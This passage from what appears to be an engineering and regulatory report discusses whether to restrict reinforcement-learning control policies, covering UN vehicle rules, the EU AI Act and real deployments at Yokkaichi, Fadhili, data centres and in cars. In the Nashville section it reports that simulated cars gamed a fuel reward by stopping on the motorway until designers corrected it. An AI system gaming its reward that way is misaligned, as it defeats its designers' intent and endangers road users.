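Recalibrating a policy's inputs can change its behavior even when its weights stay fixed. Many policies receive each reading as its distance from an average. If the average is 60 °C and that is also the target, a reading of 60 °C arrives as zero, and the policy treats zero as on target. Suppose the software keeps updating the average from recent data, and the tank runs at 64 °C for a month. The average becomes 64 °C, a reading of 64 °C now arrives as zero, and the target has in effect moved by 4 °C. The clause should bar this automatic recalibration. Adjusting the thermometer against a reference instrument is ordinary maintenance, which the technician only has to record.

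Adaptive gains are the best candidates for an exception. Suppose a program may move one PID gain between 2 and 4, and engineers have proved that the loop is stable at every value in that range and while the gain is changing. They have then examined every form the controller can take. A strict reading of the fourth clause would still forbid the program, so a company that wants to allow it should write the exception down.

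Map updates change the input to a car's policy but not the policy itself. They can still change how the car drives, for instance if a new map gives a speed limit of 80 km/h where the old one gave 50. At the UN discussion in 2023, the expert from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) pointed out that map updates could harm the performance of driver assistance and automated driving. Map updates, like the price feed and setpoint tables in a plant, fall outside the clause but need their own release procedure.

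The clause forbids scheduled automatic retraining if the new version goes into service without a person's review, even though the retraining takes place on a separate computer and the policy arguably isn't updating itself. Having a manager routinely approve each day's version satisfies the wording but adds little evidence that the version is fit for service.

### The debate at the United Nations

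Carmakers have discussed these questions with governments for years at GRVA, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles. Most who spoke on the subject wanted software to stay fixed after testing, but they disagreed on whether to write a ban into the rules.

According to the report of the September 2022 session on GRVA's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), OICA supported the working party's view that a new version of AI software needs approval before deployment if it affects a vehicle's type approval. The ITU's expert added that developers would need to freeze and test such software first. The United States questioned the need to regulate AI at all.

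In May 2023, the industry presented its own position paper. The ITU's expert praised it for describing good practice in four steps: development, testing, freezing and deployment. France welcomed the principle that developers should validate software and then freeze it. Japan raised possible concerns about the technology after deployment, and the United Kingdom wanted regulators to consider the particular challenges of testing machine learning. The ITU's expert went further than the industry and advised the working party to consider a general ban on online learning in automotive products.

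Motoring clubs had taken a similar stance two months earlier. Krid, summarising FIA Region I's position, states that self-learning functions in operation are "not allowed". In the same presentation, Krid says drivers must be able to reset or change anything the AI has learned from them, which suggests that the federation would tolerate some learning. The two demands are compatible if a car may store a driver's preferences, such as a favourite following distance, but may not retrain its driving functions.

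WP.29, the UN's main forum for vehicle regulations, adopted a guidance document rather than a ban in June 2024, following CLEPA, OICA and FIA Foundation's *Proposal amendment to the draft resolution with guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and further revisions. According to the published summary of WP.29's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), software updates from AI functions must not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. The text began as a draft resolution, but the working party changed the title to reflect that the text was still immature.

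The word "significantly" is hard to apply to a retrained policy. Engineers can often tell from a conventional program's code whether a change is significant, but with a retrained policy they have to run the tests to find out.

### Approval of new versions under Regulation No. 156

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, requires vehicle manufacturers to have a software update management system, a set of procedures for identifying, checking and documenting each update. It doesn't address learning specifically.

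Abate (2021), in *Current status on the interplay of AI, vehicle safety and responsible AI regulation*, shows how a learned function would pass through such a system. Abate works for Volvo Cars and drew up the scheme for OICA:

1. Cars in use collect data and report findings to the manufacturer.
2. The manufacturer decides whether a finding would improve the software, and discards it if not.
3. A machine-learning program produces the new software on the manufacturer's side.
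4. The manufacturer tests it against laws, standards and its own policies.
5. If the change affects type approval, an outside technical service tests it too, the authority grants approval, and the software's identification number goes up.
6. The manufacturer sends the update to the cars.

This scheme allows learning from the fleet's operating data without online learning, because each car's policy stays frozen until an approved version arrives. It also makes it possible to identify the software in each car, which addresses CLEPA's concern about individual vehicles. Its weak point is the fifth step, which depends on the manufacturer first recognising that a change affects approval.

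Some governments would like fewer approvals. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" for carmakers. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, authorities would examine how a company handles its data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring, and one benefit would be avoiding re-approval of model updates. This would speed up corrections, but the authority would be trusting the company's process instead of checking each result. It is uncertain whether authorities can judge such a process. They lack a frame of reference for auditing the development of AI, according to WP.29's *AI*, the proposal to set up a UN expert group on AI. That group now has until June 2027 to submit a formal document, according to the meeting notes of the IWG on AI (2026).

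### What the newer vehicle rules and EU law require

UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving, emphasizes in-service monitoring. This suits software that changes through approved versions, because monitoring can show when a version needs replacing. The draft regulation also had a paragraph on validating software updates, but the United Kingdom proposed deleting it in November 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. A carmaker should check whether the paragraph is in the adopted text before designing an update process around it.

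*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* covers cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. It has been in force since 24 March 2026 and lifts the earlier limit of 1,500 vehicles per type and year for this use. It contains no provision on learning or software updates. Its closest provision requires the operating manual to include a process for assessing planned changes to the conditions in which the system operates, such as a new ramp in the car park. Since it only amends the 2022 regulation, a manufacturer also has to consult that regulation and UN Regulation No. 156.

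The 2024 text of the EU AI Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning in service. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. On the tank, this requirement would cover the policy that stopped trying 50% heat after one unlucky minute.

Article 43 requires a provider to put a high-risk system through a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation at the first assessment. The tank's provider could declare, for example, that one gain will vary between 2 and 4, but not simply that the policy will improve. Both articles are among the high-risk duties, which start in December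 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023 applies earlier, from 20 January 2027. It also allows "self-evolving behaviour" under certain conditions. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at any time to keep it safe. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. If machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, an outside body must assess it. The wording leaves unclear whether a policy that engineers trained and then froze is still "self-evolving".

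A company that adopts the fourth clause is therefore stricter than EU law requires for most equipment.

### What freezing costs

A frozen policy gets worse as the plant changes around it. Suppose the tank's inlet water is at 10 °C, so that 50% heat holds it at 60 °C, and the frozen policy sets

heater power (%) = 50 + 4 × (60 − T)

The water settles at 60 °C with a clean heater. It settles at 58.9 °C when limescale cuts the heater's output by 10%, at 57.6 °C when the cut is 20%, and at 56.1 °C when it is 30%. The policy reacts to the shortfall but never removes it, because the policy adds heat only while the water is too cold.

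Whether this justifies online learning depends on how fast the plant changes. If the heater loses 1% of its output a month and the company releases a new version every quarter, the water is only 0.3 °C too cold by the time the next version arrives. Nightly learning could correct at most that 0.3 °C, and the company would have to start collecting evidence about the policy again every day.

Other plants change too fast for a quarterly release to keep up. A household waste incinerator, for example, gets different fuel with every lorry. A policy can respond to these changes with fixed weights, without continual retraining, if an instrument measures the moisture of the waste and the policy takes that measurement as an input. Without such an instrument, a policy with memory may be able to infer the moisture from how the furnace has been burning.

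Engineers can also choose training data to prepare a policy for change. According to Adelard, data concentrated on normal conditions gives better accuracy at first, while a wider spread gives a policy that is less accurate but copes better when sensors age or operations shift.

The checks need updating even while the policy stays frozen. In simulations by Jang and colleagues, repeatedly recalibrating the approval test removed more than half of the extra risk that came with a large change in conditions.

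Someone also has to notice when a frozen policy's performance declines. For cars, the European Commission has tested warning measures on a set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the policy starts following other cars more closely than it did last year, its developers could retrain it before it crashes.

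### Bounded adaptation and pre-approved changes

With bounded adaptation, the policy's weights stay frozen and a simple program adjusts one or two numbers within limits that engineers tested beforehand. For the tank, one of these numbers could be the heater's efficiency, e. The controller divides the policy's output by e before sending it to the heater. When limescale has cut the heater's output to 80% of normal, the program lowers e to 0.8, and the water settles at 60 °C again.

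The engineers might let e range from 0.6 to 1 in steps of 0.01, moving by at most one step a day. They can then test the policy at all 41 values before release. They can also calculate the worst case, in which the heater is clean but the program has wrongly lowered e to 0.6, and the thermometer reads 5 °C too low. The water then settles at about 69 °C, compared with 64 °C if e were fixed at 1. The adaptation adds about 5 °C to the error, but the water stays well below the 80 °C limit. No comparable calculation exists for a neural network whose weights can all change.

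Adjusting e won't help if the drain clogs or the valve sticks, and it may hide the fault. The program should therefore raise an alarm when e reaches its limit or moves steadily in one direction, since either could mean that the tank needs repair.

A pre-approved change plan covers larger updates. In it, the company and its assessor agree on what may change, which data the engineers may use for retraining, which tests the new version must pass, who releases it and what triggers a return to the previous version. Any other change needs a full new approval. The plan resembles the EU AI Act's rule on changes determined in advance, and it makes routine retraining much quicker. The plan satisfies the fourth clause only if a person still reviews and releases each version.

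A plan for approving retrained policies that pass agreed tests needs to limit the number of attempts. Suppose an unsafe policy has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the results are independent. If the engineers submit 50 unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An automated pipeline that retrains until something passes can test 50 versions in a weekend. The plan should therefore count failed attempts as well as successful ones, and give the testers scenarios that the developers haven't seen.

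## Plants and vehicles where learned policies have been in control

Some companies have let RL-trained policies run real equipment, for periods ranging from a few mornings to several years. One of the most fully described cases is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker, owns the column, and Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, provided the policy.

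### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The column separates butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from other hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. It runs on waste heat and steam. Operators had to hold the liquid level steady, keep the product within specification and use as much waste heat as possible to save steam. These aims conflict, and rain or snow can upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature.

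Much of the plant already ran automatically, but operators adjusted two valves on this column by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The staff had tried to automate the valves with the distributed control system (DCS), the computers that run the plant's ordinary loops, and with advanced process control, which includes methods such as MPC, but neither worked well enough. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, says in the article that the company did not want to replace PID or advanced control where they already worked.

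Yokogawa and JSR, which owned the plant at the time, began the project in August 2020 with a Japanese government subsidy. They used an RL algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Control Global's article and the announcement by Yokogawa (2022) describe four stages:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the policy on it.
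2. They checked the policy against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then against live data. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, it went back for more training.
3. For six months the policy ran in advisory mode. Operators reviewed its proposals and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS.
4. The policy then set both valves itself.

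The first closed-loop trial ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators never had to take over, and all the product met its specification. Yokogawa said, based on its own survey, that this was the first time in the world that AI had directly changed the valve settings in a chemical plant.

Rule-based limits restricted what the policy could do, and the plant kept its existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown systems. The companies also planned in advance how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned. Operators could stop the policy and return to normal DCS operation, which presumably means setting the two valves by hand, since nobody had managed to automate them before. The fallback on this column therefore depends on operators keeping a skill they have rarely needed since 2022.

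The trial also shows that operators may feel they need permission to stop a policy even when they are able to stop it themselves. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators who asked whether they could stop the AI because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The policy kept running. People normally acted on this column every 15 minutes, so the delay from a phone call probably mattered little.

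### Adoption, and the 40% saving

After the trial, the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance, and the policy then ran for most of another year. On 30 March 2023, the companies announced that the plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the policy. According to Yokogawa (2023), the policy had kept working as outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C over the year, and cut steam use and the associated CO₂ emissions by 40% compared with manual control.

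According to a footnote, that figure is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of what the column uses. If a quarter of the steam went to holding the level, for instance, a 40% cut would save 10% of the total. The baseline was also people turning valves, so the figure doesn't show how RL would compare with a well-tuned MPC system on a column where MPC works. A company predicting its own savings would also need to know whether output, raw materials and weather were similar in the two periods.

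The announcement also says that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But the customer interview says that a new version, with better stability, went into use in April 2022 after the scheduled shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, or the announcement may use "same model" loosely. Otherwise, they conflict, and the 840 hours are evidence about a policy that the plant replaced within weeks.

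The policy seems to stay frozen between releases. Yokogawa calls it "self-learning", but in the published steps the learning happens on the simulator. The staff describe building a new model while the current one runs, and say they can return to the current one if the new one performs poorly. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes a similar life cycle for Yokogawa's technology, in which two years of plant records go into a simulator, RL trains a policy on it, and the finished policy goes to a control station on site along with a report.

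The simulator in that life cycle is itself learned only from records of what operators did, so it has little data on the unusual valve movements a new policy might try. This makes the six months of advisory mode more valuable, because the test included the column's real response.

Sakura said that by 2026 the policy had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular maintenance shutdowns, without any model-related problems. He was speaking at Yokogawa's user conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the article that reports his talk. All the performance figures for the column come from Yokogawa or its customer.

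### How much the four years prove

By the 3 ÷ n rule, the 35-day trial shows only that dangerous failures are rarer than one per 280 hours, which is a weak result for a chemical plant. If there were no dangerous failures in the four years (about 35,000 hours), the bound is about one per 11,700 hours.

That is still far from SIL 1, but the policy does not have to reach that level alone, because the column, like the heated tank, has independent protection. Sakura seems to mean this when he says the AI "was never the only safety barrier".

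Three things weaken the calculation. The hours include maintenance shutdowns. They also cover at least two versions of the policy, and only the current version's hours count in full. Finally, the people who run the project judged that there were "no model-related problems", and they may not have counted times when an interlock or an operator stepped in. A log of every stop, limit and alarm would show whether this happened, and would be far more useful to a safety assessor than the steam figure.

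### A gas plant and a standard product

Yokogawa's next large installation is at Fadhili in Saudi Arabia, where the oil company Aramco removes acid gas from natural gas. The acid gas contains hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, several coordinated RL policies control the process directly. Engineers trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions.

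Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* gives preliminary reductions of 10–15% in the use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gas) and about 5% in electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way when the companies announced the project. The article credits the policies with adapting to situations that were not in their training. That could mean only that a frozen policy gives sensible outputs for unfamiliar inputs, which is not online learning. A buyer who wants to enforce the fourth clause should get the supplier to state whether the policies are frozen or keep learning during operation.

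Yokogawa made the technology part of a standard product in November 2026. *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a new version of the company's main control system with support for "AI control", on sale from 19 November. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), the policy runs inside the same controllers as the PID loops, operators follow it on their usual screens, and the plant's owner evaluates it before commissioning. That article was machine-written and nobody checked it before publication, so these details need confirming with the supplier.

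If they are right, the restriction becomes harder to enforce. Until now, putting RL in a control loop has meant a separate project with its own budget, which a safety manager would hear about. With R7.02, it could be as routine as configuring another block in the controller. A company with a ban would have to disable the function or require separate approval for it, because the engineer who configures the loops may never read the AI policy.

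The supplier's long-term aim also conflicts with two of the clauses. Yokogawa defines "industrial autonomy" as plants with "learning and adaptive capabilities" that respond with minimal human interaction. Read literally, that means less oversight and more self-updating. At the Yokkaichi column, however, engineers still decide when to change the policy.

### Water treatment

RL Core, a Canadian company, uses RL to adjust water treatment plants. Before a policy goes live, the company and the plant's operators agree on limits that the policy must stay within, for quantities such as chemical concentrations and pump speeds. RL Core engineer Revan MacQueen reports efficiency gains of 10–20% in some projects, according to *How do we ensure AI makes safe choices?* (2025), published by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). RL Core's founders are Amii fellows and MacQueen is an Amii alumnus,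 so this is not an independent assessment.

A company could truthfully report gains of 15% "in some projects" if three of its ten projects saved 15% and the rest saved nothing, although the average would be only 4.5%. Amii's article does not name a plant, give a running time, or specify whether "efficiency" refers to electricity, chemicals or both.

MacQueen says the operators are "always in control", which could mean anything from approving each action to having a stop button. According to the article, once people set the limits, the AI learns to fine-tune the process within them. If that learning happens on the running plant, the project breaks the fourth clause and possibly the first, but it may satisfy both if the learning happens beforehand.

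### Data-centre cooling

Data centre cooling resembles the tank in that the plant responds slowly, conventional controls are available, and a mistake usually costs money before it endangers anyone. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The system ran in advisory mode, recommending settings that people then applied.

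Two years later they let it control the cooling directly. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), the companies described a system that read thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted the effects of different settings and chose those predicted to use the least energy within the safety constraints. The local control system checked each instruction before applying it. Operators could leave AI mode at any time, which returned control to conventional rules. Savings rose from about 12% at the start to about 30% after about nine months as the system gathered more data.

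A ban on updates could prevent improvements like that one, although retraining offline and releasing each version by hand might have achieved much the same without letting the system update itself. Whether this was RL is also debatable, because the networks predicted results and a separate search picked the settings. A company that bans "RL" could end up allowing this system and forbidding a very similar one.

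Later trials more clearly used RL and reported smaller savings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites. The researchers were also unusually open about their difficulties, including learning from recorded data, respecting constraints and measuring the savings. In 2024 Meta reported that RL trained on a simulator had cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% at some of its data centres. All of these figures come from the companies or researchers that built the systems. They measure different things, so the fall from 40% to 9% does not mean the technology got worse.

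### A hundred cars near Nashville

In November 2022 a group of American universities, carmakers and public agencies tested RL on a busy motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. On crowded roads, one driver who brakes a little too hard can start a wave of braking that travels back through the traffic. The group tried to damp these waves with about 100 cars that drove more smoothly than the cars around them.

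In *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2025) trained the policies in simulations based on recorded traffic from the same motorway. On the road, the policy adjusted the target speed and following distance of the car's ordinary adaptive cruise control, so it worked like a supervisory controller in a plant. A human driver steered and could brake at any time, and the cruise control still maintained the gap to the car ahead.

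When the reward gave too much weight to saving fuel, the simulated cars learned to stop in the middle of the motorway, since a stationary car uses very little. The researchers added limits on the gap to the car ahead. They also included the fuel used by the cars behind, so that a policy could not score well by making other drivers use more. An audit that compared the reward for a stationary car with the reward for a normal trip would have found the stopping problem with a few lines of arithmetic.

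In simulation, the policies cut fuel use by up to 20% in the heaviest congestion while controlling fewer than one car in 20. The evidence from the road is less precise because nobody could rerun the same rush hour without the policy. Data from cameras along the motorway suggested that drivers used less fuel the closer they were behind a controlled car.

The safety evidence is limited because the trial lasted only a few mornings. If the policy had controlled each car for four hours on each of five mornings, the total would be 2,000 hours. With no dangerous failures, that would rule out only failure rates above about one per 670 hours. The trial showed that the approach works on a real road with attentive drivers, but not that it would be safe without them.

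### RL in driverless cars

RL had been used on a real car earlier, in a much riskier form. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues at the British company Wayve started with a random policy and trained it in the car itself, on a 250-metre stretch of private road (*Learning to Drive in a Day*, 2018). The reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took over. The policy learned to follow the lane in a handful of attempts. Online learning with random actions on a moving vehicle was acceptable only because the driver could take over, the speed was low and the road was empty.

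Developers of automated cars now keep the learning off the road. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, describes training its driving software with RL in a simulator, where a separate model scores the driving. Waymo uses problems from real trips as training material for the next version, which goes to the cars only after it passes the company's safety checks. The policy in the cars stays frozen between releases.

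Nvidia took a similar approach in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). Its model first learned to imitate recorded driving and to explain its decisions. RL then improved the explanations and made the car's actions match them more closely. Nvidia then tested the resulting model on city streets.

These driving networks are trained mostly by imitating human drivers, with RL as a later stage, so it is less clear than with the plants what a rule against "a policy obtained by RL" would cover. The rule might cover a network trained almost entirely by imitation and then for a week with RL. It would not cover the same network before that week, although the earlier version might well drive worse. For cars, a rule about all learned policies would make more sense than one about RL.

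Waymo's taxis also have no one at the wheel. Remote staff can respond to a car's requests for guidance but do not normally drive it, and they could not react in time to prevent most crashes. The taxis therefore fail the second clause if it is read as requiring a person who can step in. Passengers' protection comes from testing before release, limits in the software and the car's ability to stop somewhere safe.

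### Where failures would show up

The published accounts of the Yokkaichi column and the Fadhili gas plant report no accident caused by a learned policy. This is weak evidence, because the accounts were written by suppliers, customers and trade magazines, which have little reason to describe a failure. A chemical company usually has to report a serious accident to the authorities, but it can abandon an RL trial that saved no steam and tell no one.

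Failures of driverless cars are easier to find because American companies have to report crashes and announce recalls. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after some of its taxis illegally drove past stopped school buses. The recall does not show whether RL training contributed to the failure. Crash reports record what the car did but not how its policy was trained, so they cannot be used to compare RL with other methods.

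The recall also shows that when a fleet shares one frozen policy, a fault in that policy is in every car. But sharing the policy made the repair simpler, because one corrected version could go to all of them.

### Which clauses the cases satisfy

The table applies the four clauses to each case. The first clause keeps RL in the simulator. Every case fails a strict reading of it, so for that clause the table shows only where training took place.

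| Case | Trained in simulation? | Human oversight of the loop? | Reward audit? | No self-updating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | Yes | Approval for six months, then supervision with a stop button | None reported; engineers reviewed the behaviour | Probably: engineers release new versions |
| Fadhili gas plant | Yes | Extent unclear; safety interlocks remain | Not known | Not known |
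| RL Core's water plants | Not stated | Operators "in control", in an unspecified way | None reported; operators help set hard limits | Not stated |
| Google's data centres, 2018 | No: learned from plant data | Supervision, with conventional rules as fallback | Not known | Unclear: it improved as data accumulated |
| Nashville motorway | Yes | Supervision by a driver at the wheel | Designers corrected the reward; no formal audit reported | Yes, while driving |
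| Wayve's first car, 2018 | No: learned on the road | Supervision by a safety driver | None reported | No |
| Waymo's taxis | Partly: also learned from recorded driving | No one at the wheel | Not known | Yes, as Waymo describes it |

The restriction would have ruled out all of the closed-loop cases if "oversight" means approving every action, but it would have allowed most of them if "oversight" means supervision. This definition therefore affects which cases are allowed more than all the other terms of the restriction combined.

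The third clause has the least support in practice. Takamitsu Matsubara, who helped develop the Yokkaichi algorithm, calls the design of the reward function the key to RL, but the announcements about the column include no formula for the reward and no mention of an audit of it. The engineers did examine the policy's behaviour closely, which would catch some of the faults that a reward audit would.

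### What a strict ban would give up

If JSR had kept RL in the simulator, operators at Yokkaichi would probably still be adjusting two valves every 15 minutes, day and night. The plant would also be using more steam, if the supplier's figure is roughly right. There may be many similar loops elsewhere. *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations* (van der Bijl, 2023) cites expert estimates that more than 65% of process control loops underperform and that up to 30% run in manual mode.

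Those percentages come from Van der Bijl, who works for Yokogawa, and they overstate what RL could add. Many loops underperform because a valve sticks or because nobody has retuned the PID controller for years, and a technician can fix both without AI. The better candidates are loops like the two at Yokkaichi, where conventional methods have failed and people still do the work by hand. No one has published a figure for how common such loops are.

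A ban on closed-loop mode would also leave advisory mode available. This was practical at Yokkaichi because the policy made only one decision every 15 minutes, or 32 in an eight-hour shift, compared with 480 on the tank. The ban would therefore forgo only the extra benefit of letting the policy act rather than advise. The companies ran the column both ways but did not publish a comparison of the savings. Closed-loop control probably does better, since the staff say that a person cannot work both valves at once as the policy does. It also spares operators the typing. But if advice alone delivered, say, 30 of the 40 percentage points, a cautious company could keep its ban and still get most of the benefit.

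The reported successes are also a favourable sample, because suppliers choose which projects to announce and plants choose which loops to try first. ENEOS Materials looked for a loop with good data, a clear objective and frequent manual work. That is sensible engineering, but it makes success more likely than on an average loop. The industrial cases also had equipment that could stop the process if the policy failed, so they provide little evidence about loops without such protection and none about a policy that replaces it.

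Within those limits, the record at Yokkaichi is hard to reconcile with a ban that allows no exceptions. A learned policy has controlled a slow loop there for four years, after six months of advisory operation, with independent shutdown and a tested way back to manual control. Even if the steam figure is discounted, it is hard to see what harm a ban would have prevented there. The record does not support the same conclusion for a driverless car, which has no such independent shutdown.
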